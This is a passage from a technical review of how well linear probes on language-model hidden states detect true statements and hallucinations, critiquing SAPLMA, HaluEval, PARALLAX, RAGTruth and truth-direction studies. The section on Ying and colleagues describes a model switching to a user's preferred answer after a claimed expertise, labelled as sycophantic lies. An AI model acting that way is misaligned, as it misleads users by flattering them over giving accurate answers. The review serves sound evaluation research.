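Here $\Omega$ is the set of all such pairs, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Since both answers in a pair are to the same question, familiarity with the subject can't help.

"Inside-Out: Hidden Factual Knowledge in LLMs" sampled 1,000 answers per question from Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, using about 1,700 questions, and trained a linear classifier on the models' hidden states for question-answer pairs. For all three models, the classifier ranked the answers better than any score based on the model's output probabilities, including the probability of "True" when the model was asked to check an answer. The relative gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer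 above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

So removing information about the question doesn't by itself reduce a probe to near chance. But a thousand samples include many wrong answers that the model finds very unlikely, and these are probably easier to reject than Lancelot. For 64% of questions, the samples also didn't include the correct answer and the researchers added it, so many of the pairs don't compare two answers the model wrote. The classifier trained on the same four kinds of fact it was tested on. It probably also had an advantage over the probes on the quiz answers because its input included the question.

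### Answers without their questions

Servedio and colleagues define the final dataset as a set of answers and labels, without the questions:

$$D = \{(a_{i,k}, v_{i,k}) : |p_i-0.5|<0.1\}$$

Servedio and colleagues don't describe putting the question back in front of an answer before reading its hidden state, and their examples of SAPLMA's predictions are all standalone sentences. A public SAPLMA probe, ZaandaTeika's *FactHiddenCheck-Llama2-7B*, weakly supports the reading that they gave the model each answer without its question. The probe follows the paper's experimental stack, according to its description, and feeds each statement to the model alone. ZaandaTeika warns that this works badly for answers of one or two tokens and recommends including the question where possible. But the probe comes from a third party, so it can't settle what Servedio and colleagues did.

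If the question was missing from the input, the model processed its own answer as the start of a new document, so its hidden states differed from the ones it had while answering. A probe on those states couldn't detect how well the answer fitted the question, or any competition between Arthur and Lancelot as candidate names just before the model wrote one.

The labels might also match the truth of the sentences less well, because GPT-4o mini judged whether each sentence correctly answered its question, and a true sentence can be a wrong answer. If the question is who won Super Bowl XX and the model writes "Super Bowl XX was an American football game", the judge should mark the sentence as incorrect, but a probe that detected truth would classify it as true. Such cases are probably uncommon, since the examples in the prompt encouraged answers that restate the question.

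Some predictions suggest that wording affected the probe at least as much as truth did. For Llama 2-7b, the probe gave "Roquefort cheese is made from sheep's milk" a score of 0.794 and the same sentence with "cow's milk" 0.851, so it rated the false version more likely to be true. When the model wrote the true claim in reverse order, starting with "The milk of sheep", the score fell to 0.488.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) hypothesizes that a consistent representation of truth should depend on a sentence's meaning and not on its syntax. SAPLMA fails this criterion on the Roquefort sentences. The synthetic tests were unlikely to reveal the problem because templates keep the wording fixed. The paper's own probes for Llama-3.1-8B carried over from simple statements to statements joined by "and" or "or", though less well to "or" on some topics.

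### Judge errors and small training sets

Labelling mistakes lower the measured accuracy of any probe. If the judge gets a share $\varepsilon$ of the test labels wrong at random, a probe with a real accuracy of $A$ will appear to have

$$A_{\text{measured}} = 0.5 + (1-2\varepsilon)(A-0.5)$$

About a third of the test labels would have to be wrong for a true accuracy of 0.769, the figure for the refined dataset, to be measured as 0.594. If 10% of the labels were wrong, a measured accuracy of 0.594 would mean a true accuracy of about 0.62. Mistakes in the training labels would lower accuracy somewhat further, but judge errors alone seem unlikely to explain the result.

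The half-right filter may collect the judge's errors. Suppose a model answers a question correctly every time, but the reference answer is unclear and the judge marks only half of the answers correct. The question then looks half-right and enters the dataset with labels unrelated to truth. TriviaQA's reference answers can be odd enough to cause this. One of the three examples in the judge's prompt concerns a hit by the band Exile, and the list of accepted answers includes "Banishment" and "Exile in Greek tragedy". Servedio and colleagues acknowledge that more human checking would help. Hand-checking a few hundred answers from the filtered set would give a good estimate of the error rate.

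Small training sets explain the results on SQuAD 2.0 and TruthfulQA more convincingly than the results on TriviaQA. For OPT-6.7b, the TruthfulQA probes were trained on only about 165 answers. TriviaQA supplied around 5,000 answers, almost as many as the True-False dataset has sentences, although they cover only about 500 to 700 questions, with seven to ten answers each. But the refined synthetic dataset was smaller, and the probe tested on its sentences about cities scored 0.930 after training on only 896 sentences about other topics. If the TriviaQA answers contained an equally clear signal, 5,000 of them should have been enough.

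A weaker signal might need more data or longer training. Servedio and colleagues kept SAPLMA's five training epochs, a number Azaria and Mitchell hadn't tuned even for synthetic statements. *When Answers Stray from Questions* (2026) trains its own small network for 30 epochs on answers to questions from several collections, including TriviaQA and SQuAD.

### Newer models

OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b date from 2022 and 2023, and neither version was trained to follow instructions. Marks and Tegmark found that true and false statements separated more consistently in larger models, so newer or larger ones might give better results. Servedio and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

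Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) came closest to a replication in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*. They retrained SAPLMA on answers and summaries by Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, then tested it on the same dataset and on progressively less similar ones. They didn't select half-right questions, and they averaged the hidden states over all tokens of the response instead of using only the last token's.

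Their measure is the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR). It rejects answers one by one, starting with those that the detector rates as least reliable, and tracks the average correctness of the rest:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{detector}}-\text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{perfect}}-\text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}$$

Each AUC is the area under the resulting curve. Perfect ordering gives 1 and random ordering gives 0, so the values aren't comparable with accuracies. The table below shows averages over three collections of short answers, including TriviaQA, for probes on a middle layer.

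| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Several other datasets, some for the same task | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| One other question-answering dataset | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Several datasets for a different task | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| No probe, only the probability of the answer | 0.57 | 0.64 |

A SAPLMA-style probe can clearly learn something from a newer model's own answers. When Stacey and colleagues trained and tested one on the same dataset, it did far better than chance, and its performance fell as the training data became less similar to the test data. They also found that linear probes could still do well on each dataset separately, so the hidden states contained the information, but how they encoded it seemed to change between datasets. This is an ordinary failure to transfer. On Servedio and colleagues' quiz answers, by contrast, even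 training on similar data gave only 0.594.

These results are limited evidence that the probes detect truth, because the probability of the whole answer (last row) did better than the probe for Gemma-2-9B and almost as well for Llama-3.1-8B. Stacey and colleagues' datasets include questions the model answers reliably and questions it can't answer at all, so both methods could do well by detecting the model's confidence. That signal would be much weaker on questions the model gets right about half the time. For longer responses, the probes scored 0.32 when trained on the same dataset, and 0.03 and 0.01 when trained on several others.

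The difficulties also persist in newer models, even on constructed statements. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) tested 16 models and concluded that common probing methods don't provide a reliable direction for truth that transfers between datasets. They found that in some settings the probes did worse than simply asking the model. They also found a third kind of signal, for statements that are neither true nor false to the model, which a probe with only two outputs can't represent. Half-right questions might fall into this third group if the model often has no settled answer to them, but nobody seems to have tested that.

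None of these studies simply repeats Servedio and colleagues' procedure on a newer model. Each also changes the questions, the context or the tokens the probe reads.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A researcher could start with the same sampled answers and change one condition at a time. The sample should include every question that has at least one right and one wrong answer, whether the model gets it right one time in ten or nine times in ten. People should check enough labels to estimate the judge's error rate for each group. Scoring pairs of answers to the same question, as Gekhman and colleagues do, would keep familiarity with the subject from raising the result when easier questions are added.

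The researcher would run every answer through the model once alone and once after its original prompt, and train a separate probe on each. A large gain from adding the prompt would mean that leaving out the questions had hidden much of the signal. If the gain appeared only on questions the model usually gets right or usually gets wrong, the half-right filter would be the better explanation. Training on increasing numbers of questions would show whether the score was still rising at 700 questions. Repeating the experiment with a newer model of similar size would test the effect of the model's age.

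One more comparison would show whether a probe fails because the model's answers are inconsistent or because the model wrote the text. For questions the model always answers correctly, the researcher could pair its answer with a false one that it didn't write, in the same form and with similar perplexity. If the probe separated these pairs well but still failed on questions the model answers correctly only about half the time, the difficulty would lie mainly in facts on which the model's answers vary. If it failed on both, even with the question placed before each answer and the labels checked, that would be much stronger evidence that this probe can't read a general truth signal.

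## Made and naturally occurring errors in text based on a source

A probe can fail on quiz questions because the model never learned the answer. This is less of a problem when a model summarises an article or answers from a passage, because the prompt contains the necessary information. The relevant errors in these tasks are unfaithful statements, meaning statements the source doesn't support. Researchers can also compare the errors a model makes by itself with errors that people or programs insert on purpose.

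CH-Wang and colleagues made this comparison with Llama 2 13B on three tasks: summarising news articles, replying in a conversation using a given fact, and describing a restaurant from a list of attributes.

### Two ways to get unfaithful text

To collect the sampled errors, CH-Wang and colleagues had the model do each task and had people mark its mistakes. Their prompts included no examples for summaries, two for dialogue and nine for the restaurant task. They chose these numbers in a pilot to balance faithful and unfaithful responses, so they had some influence on how often the "natural" errors occurred.

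The made errors were based on responses written by people. For summaries, CH-Wang and colleagues used BUMP, an existing dataset in which people had edited reference summaries to make them unfaithful. For the other two tasks, they kept the reference response and had ChatGPT alter the source, correcting its failed attempts by hand. In one dialogue example, Elvis is one of the most famous musicians of the 20th century in the reply but one of the least well known in the altered source.

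For restaurants, a program took a list of $n$ attributes, picked a random number $k$ between 1 and $n-1$, and removed or replaced $k$ of them, so on average half the list changed. But under the guidelines for sampled errors, even very small differences count as errors, such as writing "1 out of 5" for a restaurant whose customer rating is "low".

Changing the source instead of editing the response keeps ordinary human descriptions in both the faithful and unfaithful examples, so the wording of the response alone shouldn't reveal the label. But the mismatch with the source can be much larger than in the model's own mistakes.

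Three annotators marked the smallest parts of each sampled response that would have to change to make it faithful to the source. A token counted as hallucinated if at least two of them marked it, and so did a response that contained any such token. Agreement between the annotators, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.39 for summaries, 0.50 for dialogue and 0.55 for restaurants.

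Under the guidelines, a dialogue reply such as "yea it is pretty hard" counts as a hallucination from start to finish because it uses nothing from the given fact. A probe could learn to recognise replies like this without checking any claim against the source, which may partly explain why scores on dialogue were so high.

### Pooling over a whole response

A long response may contain a single wrong word, and the last token's hidden state may not reflect it clearly. CH-Wang and colleagues therefore used an attention-pooling probe, which combines the hidden states $\mathbf{h}_j$ of all the response's tokens:

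$$p=\sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\bar{\mathbf{h}}),\qquad \bar{\mathbf{h}}=\sum_j\alpha_j\mathbf{h}_j,\qquad \alpha_j=\frac{e^{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{h}_j}}{\sum_k e^{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{h}_k}}$$

Training fits both $\mathbf{w}$ and $\mathbf{q}$, and $\mathbf{q}$ determines how much each token counts. Because $\mathbf{w}\cdot\bar{\mathbf{h}}=\sum_j\alpha_j(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}_j)$, the response's score before the sigmoid is a weighted average of the tokens' scores. If three tokens have $\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{h}$ equal to 0, 0 and 2, their weights are 0.11, 0.11 and 0.79, so the third token largely determines the result.

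The scores below are for an ensemble, a logistic regression that combines the outputs of separate pooling probes from all the layers. CH-Wang and colleagues trained on 70% of the data, used 10% to choose settings and tested on the remaining 20%.

### Training on one kind of error and testing on the other

All figures are F1 scores for deciding whether a response contains a hallucination:

| Training data or method | Test errors | Summaries | Dialogue | Restaurants |
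|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled errors | Sampled | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Made errors | Sampled | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Average log-probability | Sampled | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Tuned coin | Sampled | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Made errors | Made | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Sampled errors | Made | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Flagging everything | Made | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The probe trained on made errors scored a nearly perfect 0.99 on made errors in restaurant descriptions, but on descriptions the model wrote itself, it did no better than a coin tuned for the best F1. It clearly beat the coin on summaries, but on dialogue its advantage was only 0.04, on a test set of about 185 replies. On all three tasks, it scored within 0.02 of a detector that uses only the average log-probability of the tokens, so probing the hidden states added almost nothing.

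CH-Wang and colleagues also trained probes on sampled errors from one task and tested them on another. Probes trained on dialogue scored 0.67 on summaries and 0.71 on restaurants, and probes trained on restaurants scored 0.81 on dialogue. Probes trained on made errors from the task they were tested on had similar scores, so matching the kind of source and response evidently didn't make up for training on a different kind of error.

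Transfer in the other direction was much better for two of the tasks. Probes trained on sampled errors scored 0.90 on made errors in dialogue and 0.94 on those in restaurant descriptions, far above the 0.67 for flagging everything. This asymmetry makes sense if the made errors are easier to detect. A probe trained to detect one slightly wrong attribute will probably also detect an error when half the attributes are wrong, but training on large mismatches doesn't require a probe to learn to detect small ones.

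The exception is the 0.17 on summaries. Half of the made summaries are unfaithful, so a probe that flagged them at random would get an F1 of 0.17 by flagging about 10%. If all its flags were correct, it would get the same F1 by finding about 9% of the errors. Either way, the probe missed roughly nine in ten unfaithful summaries. But this may be only because the threshold shifted, so the score doesn't show whether the probe still ranked unfaithful summaries above faithful ones. The same is true of the 0.06 that a probe trained on summaries scored on restaurants.

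The summary results also deserve less weight because the BUMP dataset has 1,778 summaries, compared with 4,684 sampled ones, and its annotators followed different instructions. CH-Wang and colleagues matched the training set sizes for dialogue and restaurants, so those comparisons are cleaner.

The comparison is still confounded in all three tasks because the sampled errors are in text that Llama 2 wrote and the made errors are in text that people wrote. The drop from 0.90 to 0.71 on restaurants could come from the different errors, the different authors or both. Making errors by taking the model's own faithful descriptions and altering the source so that they no longer matched it would have kept the author the same.

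### What other model sizes reveal about the signal

Probes trained on the hidden states of the 7- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 detected the 13-billion-parameter version's errors about equally well. This is useful for monitoring a large model with a smaller one, but it also limits what the probe can show about the model that made the errors.

The hidden states of the other two models, which had only processed the source and the finished response, contained enough information to detect the errors. The simplest explanation is that any of these models represents some mismatch between a response and its source when it processes them. The writer may also have represented the mismatch, since it processes its own words too, but this isn't evidence that it had privileged knowledge of the errors. If the probe had worked only on the writer's hidden states, it might have been detecting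 something private, such as a trace of the writer's uncertainty.

CH-Wang and colleagues answer the question in their title with "Yes, they do". Their probes trained on thousands of labels from the same annotators, while their baselines include ready-made text classifiers, prompts to ChatGPT and measures with a tuned threshold. Part of the probes' advantage may therefore come from the labels instead of the hidden states. The baselines don't include a classifier trained on the same labels but given only the source and response, which would help show whether the hidden states contain anything that can't be learned from the text alone.

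The comparison with a human expert has a similar problem. The expert, who had studied the annotated training data, scored 0.55 on summaries, 0.89 on dialogue and 0.79 on restaurants, below the probes on all three. On summaries, the expert also did worse than average log-probability did. Since the original annotators agreed only moderately, a probe can beat an expert partly by learning which differences those annotators tended to mark.

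Two further results suggest that part of the signal may be fairly shallow. Probes reached 95% of their best F1 score as early as the fourth layer, and they detected unsupported additions more easily than direct contradictions. An addition such as "fine dining" can look suspicious from its wording alone, whereas detecting a contradiction requires comparing the text with a specific part of the source. Neither result is decisive, because flagging everything can give an F1 score close to 95% of the best one.

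### Near-perfect scores on HaluEval

Many detector studies test on collections that other researchers have labelled. *HaluEval* (2023), one of the most widely used, instructed ChatGPT to write hallucinated answers and then filtered them to keep the difficult ones. It acknowledges that the quality of the examples depends on how well ChatGPT followed complex instructions.

In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) tested SAPLMA-style probes on the question-answering part of HaluEval, using three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each input contained a passage, a question and one candidate answer, and the probe read the hidden state of the answer's last token. Linear probes had AUROCs of 0.998 for Llama 3.1 and Mistral and 0.997 for Qwen2.5. The test set contained 80 of the 400 examples, so an AUROC of 0.998 means that about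 three of the 1,600 pairs of a right and a wrong answer were in the wrong order.

The right answers come from HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset whose reference answers are usually a few words long, and the wrong ones come from ChatGPT, so the models wrote none of them. One wrong answer is "750 7th Avenue and 101 Park Avenue are located in Albany, New York". If the wrong answers are often full sentences like this one, a classifier could separate many of them from the right ones by length or by the final full stop. Aiersilan didn't test a text-only baseline, so it isn't clear how much of the 0.998 depends on the hidden states.

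Another of Aiersilan's results makes a surface cue a more likely explanation. A measure of how widely the last token spreads its attention in the first layer had an AUROC of 0.941 on HaluEval with Llama 3.1. Aiersilan suggests that attention concentrates on the relevant words when the passage supports the answer. But first-layer attention uses representations of individual tokens that the model has not yet combined. It can therefore respond to which words occur, and perhaps to a word that the answer and passage share, but hardly to whether the passage supports the answer.

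Aiersilan notes that the result has not been tested on text that the model generates freely. The study also found that detectors based on sampling several answers performed at chance. Aiersilan attributes this to the set-up, because such detectors measure how much the model's own answers vary and never use the supplied answer.

### PARALLAX and the text in the prompt

Hussain and Kantarcioglu argue in *PARALLAX*, a preprint from May 2026, that much of the reported progress in detecting hallucinations comes from the way benchmarks are built. They evaluated 22 detection methods on six collections, using 12 models of 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. They tested every method on every collection only with Llama 3.3 70B. With the other 11 models, they tested a few methods on two collections.

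Hussain and Kantarcioglu used prompts that contained both answers for the first four collections in the table below, and classed HaluBench and RAGTruth as freely generated. All AUROCs are for Llama 3.3 70B. SAPLMA here is a logistic regression on one layer. DRIFT, Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own probe, uses changes in the hidden state between four upper layers.

| Collection | Text similarity only | SAPLMA | DRIFT |
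|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| MedHallu (medical questions) | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Legal cases | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| HaluBench | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| RAGTruth | none | 0.46 | 0.47 |

They concluded that SAPLMA and DRIFT detect something real on HaluBench, that most other methods fail once the prompt no longer reveals the answer, and that no method works on RAGTruth. Their general suspicion of made errors is consistent with the results on restaurant descriptions, but the details of their argument are much weaker.

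The text-only score is the cosine similarity between the hallucinated answer and the reference answer, based on the words they contain:

$$s=\cos\big(\text{tfidf}(r_{\text{hal}}),\,\text{tfidf}(r_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

The formula scores pairs, but AUROC requires a score for each answer. If both answers in a pair get the pair's score, right and wrong answers have identical scores overall and AUROC is exactly 0.5. If the formula instead compares each answer with the reference, the reference scores 1 against itself and nearly every wrong answer scores less, so AUROC should be close to 1 on every collection, which doesn't fit the 0.69 on TruthfulQA. The formula therefore doesn't explain the 0.98 on HaluEval, although a proper text-only classifier might well score highly there.

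HaluEval also doesn't require showing a model both answers. Aiersilan showed one at a time, and the SAPLMA-style probes were nearly perfect, while SAPLMA scored 0.54 in Hussain and Kantarcioglu's set-up, where the prompt contained both. For this probe, including both answers seems to have hidden the signal instead of inflating it.

The DRIFT paper's best evidence is that DRIFT's AUROC on HaluEval's questions fell from 0.96 on the supplied answers to 0.62 on answers Llama 3.3 70B wrote freely. But the paper doesn't explain how the new answers were labelled, and its results for the supplied answers are inconsistent. DRIFT scores 0.96 in the main results, 0.91 in a table of verification checks and 0.64 in a table of transfer between collections. If measured from 0.64, the drop would be only 0.02.

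### How HaluBench's answers were made

The 0.91 on HaluBench would be an important result if the answers had been freely generated, but most of them weren't. Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues (2024), in *Lynx*, built the benchmark from about 14,900 examples:

| Source | Examples | Origin of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 10,000 | References from HotpotQA and false answers by ChatGPT |
| Four collections of questions on finance, medicine and general reading | 4,000 | Reference answers, half of them altered by GPT-4o |
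| RAGTruth | 900 | Responses that models wrote while doing a task |

Only about 6% of the examples contain text from a model doing an ordinary task. For the four question collections, Ravi and colleagues asked GPT-4o to change each reference answer as little as possible while making it inconsistent with the passage. The resulting errors were still made deliberately, though with more care than random substitutions, and people who checked a sample of the labels agreed with 90% to 96% of them.

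Two thirds of HaluBench also comes from HaluEval, one of the collections that Hussain and Kantarcioglu set aside as contaminated. This may explain why, in their transfer results, a DRIFT probe trained on HaluEval had an AUROC of 0.725 on HaluBench, the highest for any pair of different collections, even though they had placed the two in opposite categories.

SAPLMA's 0.91 is another high score on made errors, like its original scores on the True-False dataset. A simple probe can therefore often separate reference answers from altered or invented ones when the model also has the passage. Hussain and Kantarcioglu state that their text-only score is at chance on freely generated collections, but it reaches 0.77 on HaluBench, which suggests the probe could be relying partly on wording.

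The results across models support the earlier point about readers and writers. SAPLMA averaged 0.879 on HaluBench over the 12 models, and its score was about the same for a model with 3.8 billion parameters (0.891) as for one with 72 billion (0.885). All 12 models were given answers that other systems or people had written.

### Chance-level scores on RAGTruth

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) contains errors that models made while doing ordinary tasks. Six models responded to the same 2,965 prompts, giving 17,790 responses. Each prompt contained source material for answering a question, summarising news or describing a business. Two people labelled each response independently, with a third review when they differed considerably. For 91.8% of responses, the two agreed on whether there was a hallucination.

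The errors can be small. In one example, the source gives 20 to 32 weeks of pregnancy as the recommended time for a 3D ultrasound, and 24 to 30 weeks as the time for the best pictures. The response gives 20 to 32 weeks for the best pictures. Niu and colleagues built the corpus partly because they expected artificial hallucinations to differ substantially from natural ones like this.

The RAGTruth responses came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2, none of which is among Hussain and Kantarcioglu's 12 models. Llama 3.3 70B's score on RAGTruth was therefore also measured on other models' text, and it doesn't show whether a probe could detect mistakes in Llama 3.3 70B's own text.

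Reading another model's text doesn't by itself explain a score at chance, because the different sizes of Llama 2 detect each other's errors well. The labels can also be learned. Niu and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B to mark hallucinations from the source and response, and it reached an F1 of 0.787, compared with about 0.60 for flagging every response at the corpus's overall hallucination rate of 43%. However, this detector had far more training data. *LUMINA* (2025) describes *RAGTruth*'s split as 15,090 responses for training and 2,700 for testing, while Hussain and Kantarcioglu used 500 in total.

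They held out 20% of their examples, which leaves 100 for testing, about 31 in one class and 69 in the other. The standard error of an AUROC at chance is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{n_1+n_2+1}{12\,n_1n_2}}=\sqrt{\frac{101}{12\cdot31\cdot69}}\approx0.063$$

so the 95% margin is about ±0.12. Every score between 0.43 and 0.57 is well inside it, and a probe with a true AUROC of 0.60 could easily score 0.50 on such a small test. The confidence intervals in *PARALLAX* are narrower than 100 examples would allow. For DRIFT on HaluBench, the interval from 0.889 to 0.938 is about what 500 examples would give. If all 500 examples also counted on RAGTruth, the margin would be about ±0.055, but then it isn't clear how the researchers kept training and test data apart.

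The claim that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 also conflicts with the paper's table. A probe on how much the hidden states vary across ten sampled answers scored 0.78 on RAGTruth, and another method scored 0.39. If the 0.78 is right, methods that use hidden states can work on RAGTruth. If it's a mistake, the other figures need checking too.

Another reason to doubt the chance-level scores is that the six models made errors at very different rates. On questions and news summaries, the parts that Hussain and Kantarcioglu seem to have used, Mistral 7B hallucinated in 995 of 1,932 responses and GPT-4 in only 122. A detector that ranked responses only by their model's error rate would have an AUROC of about 0.74, based on Niu and colleagues' counts. Models have recognisable styles, so a trained probe should be able to pick up some of this difference. Scores around 0.47 suggest that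 the sample was too small or came mostly from one model, or that something went wrong in the processing.

The same calculation is a reason to be cautious about high scores on RAGTruth, because errors that models make naturally also come with shortcut cues. Besides the writer, the task helps predict whether a response contains a hallucination. Hallucinations appear in 69% of the business descriptions, compared with about 30% of the other responses. Longer responses also tend to contain more errors. A probe could score well by combining these cues without comparing any claim with its source.

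Testing a probe on one writer's responses to one task would remove two of these cues. RAGTruth allows this because it has 2,965 labelled responses from each of three Llama 2 models, whose hidden states researchers can read. *LUMINA* also uses an additional test set of annotated responses by Llama 3 8B. With either dataset, researchers could probe the same model that made the errors.

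## Whether the fault lies in the probe or in the model's representation of truth

A probe that works on one dataset and fails on another may have the wrong weights, when other weights would have worked on both. The model may also represent correctness differently in each task, so that no single set of weights works for all of them. Or the hidden states may stop separating true statements from false ones when the wording is unusual, in which case no probe could work on the new text.

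Two experiments help show whether the fault lies in the probe or in the model's representation of truth. The first is to train a new probe on the text where the old probe failed. The second is to train a probe on many kinds of text and test it on a kind it wasn't trained on.

| Explanation | New probe, trained and tested on the new text | Probe trained on many kinds of text, tested on one left out |
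|---|---|---|
| The old probe learned its dataset, but a general truth direction exists | Works | Works |
| The model encodes correctness differently in each task | Works | Fails |
| The representation breaks down on the new text | Fails | Fails |

More than one explanation can apply to the same probe. A probe may also fail in both columns because the model never learned the facts. Retraining barely helped on Servedio and colleagues' half-right quiz answers, and a lack of knowledge or a fragile representation could explain this equally well.

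### Training on more kinds of text

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, compared probes trained on narrow and broad data, using Llama 2-7b-chat, a model from 2023. They first trained a logistic probe only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite misconceptions. The probe was 82.3% accurate on other TruthfulQA answers but averaged 54.4% on eight other datasets, close to guessing. Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave about 63% accuracy on both.

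Liu and colleagues then trained a probe on 41 datasets covering 14 tasks. The eight test datasets came from three tasks left out of the training: short-answer questions, summaries, and choosing how a story or sentence continues. The probe's accuracy was 69.2%, compared with 64.8% for asking the model. A simpler probe, which uses the difference between the average true and average false representations, reached 70.5%. Accuracy generally rose as they added tasks, while ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. So the narrow probe's training data probably lacked variety more than it lacked examples.

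We would expect this pattern if a general truth direction exists, but the way they made the false answers allows another explanation. For multiple-choice questions they picked a wrong option at random, and for many other datasets, including TriviaQA, they had GPT-4 write convincing false answers. In both the training data and some of the test data, a probe could therefore tell true answers from false ones partly by detecting which ones GPT-4 wrote. Adding datasets removes such a cue only if the cue varies between them.

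When Liu and colleagues added training examples from the test datasets, the logistic probe's accuracy rose from 64% to 90% on one set of news summaries and from 81% to 96% on another, but only from 71% to 75% on TriviaQA. Either the constructed summaries contained cues of their own, or the model represents unfaithfulness in a summary differently from a wrong answer to a question.

The probe's advantage over asking the model also varied between models. The simpler probe scored 77.1% on Mistral 7B, 13 points above the better baseline. On Llama 2-13b-chat it scored 73.9%, compared with 72.7% for asking the model.

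A forum post by the user mishajw, *How well do truth probes generalise?*, reports a similar experiment with about 1,500 probes and 18 datasets. It measures "recovered accuracy", the probe's accuracy divided by that of the best probe trained on the test dataset. In the middle and late layers of Llama-2-13b-chat, 36% of probes had a recovered accuracy above 80%. A probe can reach that level without being very accurate. If the best probe on a yes/no dataset has 90% accuracy, recovering 80% of it means an accuracy of 72%. If the best probe has 62.5% accuracy, guessing recovers 80%, because guessing is right 50% of the time.

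### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested transfer more systematically on Llama 3.3 70B. They collected statements whose truth depends on definitions, empirical facts, logic, a work of fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"), or what counts as ethical behaviour. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 1,200 statements for each of the first four types, and the ethical ones came from an existing dataset.

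Probes had AUROCs above 0.95 on the type they were trained on and transferred well to the other four types. But they did badly on two further datasets, with AUROCs of about 0.55.

One of these contains sycophantic lies. The researchers asked the model a science question, then asked it again after a fake biography in which the user claimed expertise and named a preferred answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie, so the label records whether the model changed its answer, not whether the answer is true.

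The other dataset puts statements from the True-False dataset after an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. Ying and colleagues label the true statements as lies because the user expects false ones, so these labels are the reverse of the truth labels. A probe trained on this "expectation-inverted" dataset had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five ordinary types, the lowest score in the study. Reversing its output gives an AUROC of about 0.72, so the probe had picked up something correlated with truth, but with the opposite sign.

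A probe that tracked only literal truth should score near 0 on the inverted labels, and one that tracked what the prompt calls for should score near 1. A score around 0.55 suggests that the probe tracks a mixture of the two, or that the instruction disrupts the probe's signal. Von Klinski and colleagues found similarly mixed results when they tested truth against compliance.

Ying and colleagues then trained one probe on all the domains together. It performed well on every domain, so they concluded that a domain-general truth direction exists and that narrower training had failed to find it. This is the best-known argument that poor transfer is the probe's fault, but it needs two qualifications.

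If the direction ranks true statements higher in ordinary data but false statements higher after the instruction to be dishonest, it can't represent literal truth. It is closer to representing whether a statement is what the context calls for. That might be more useful to detect for some purposes, but fact-checking requires detecting literal truth.

Joint training can also succeed when the domains share nothing. Suppose that true and false statements in task A differ only along a direction $\mathbf{u}_A$, and in task B only along a perpendicular direction $\mathbf{u}_B$, and that neither task's hidden states vary along the other's direction. The probe

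$$\mathbf{w}=\mathbf{u}_A+\mathbf{u}_B$$

then separates true from false perfectly in both tasks, because each half of the sum does nothing in the other task. With thousands of dimensions available, one probe could combine many such directions. It would fail on a new task C, so a test on a domain left out of the training is the more informative one. The transfer among the five ordinary types is good evidence of this kind. The joint probe's success on sycophancy is weaker, since the training data included labelled sycophantic lies.

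Ying and colleagues also looked for general and domain-specific directions separately. They trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the hidden states, trained another on what remained, and repeated this. The first direction had an accuracy of at least 0.85 in every domain. After removing several shared directions, they could still find new ones that were accurate in one domain and near chance in the others. Training a probe on a single domain doesn't favor the general directions over the specific ones, so the probe will usually mix them.

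### Comparing the directions of two probes

Some researchers have argued for separate representations of truth because probes from different tasks point in nearly perpendicular directions. Ying and colleagues show why this is weak evidence. They compare two probes' weights $\mathbf{w}_A$ and $\mathbf{w}_B$ with

$$\cos_\Sigma(\mathbf{w}_A,\mathbf{w}_B)=\frac{\mathbf{w}_A^\top\Sigma\,\mathbf{w}_B}{\sqrt{\mathbf{w}_A^\top\Sigma\,\mathbf{w}_A}\,\sqrt{\mathbf{w}_B^\top\Sigma\,\mathbf{w}_B}}$$

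where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test data. The ordinary cosine is the same formula without $\Sigma$.

Suppose that hidden states have only two numbers, which are uncorrelated and have variances of 100 and 0.01. The probes $(1, 5)$ and $(1, -5)$ have an ordinary cosine of $-0.92$, so they seem nearly opposite. But the second number hardly varies, so it hardly affects either probe's score. When the cosine is weighted by the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, it becomes $99.75/100.25\approx0.995$, and the two probes rank statements almost identically.

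This measure explained 98% of the variance in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The high figure is not very surprising, because the measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores (before the sigmoid) on the test data. If probe B was trained on that data and is nearly perfect there, any probe whose scores correlate strongly with B's will also do well. The measure therefore describes how well probes transfer but not why, and computing it requires labelled data from the new domain. It does show that a probe can transfer well to another probe's domain even when their weights are perpendicular.

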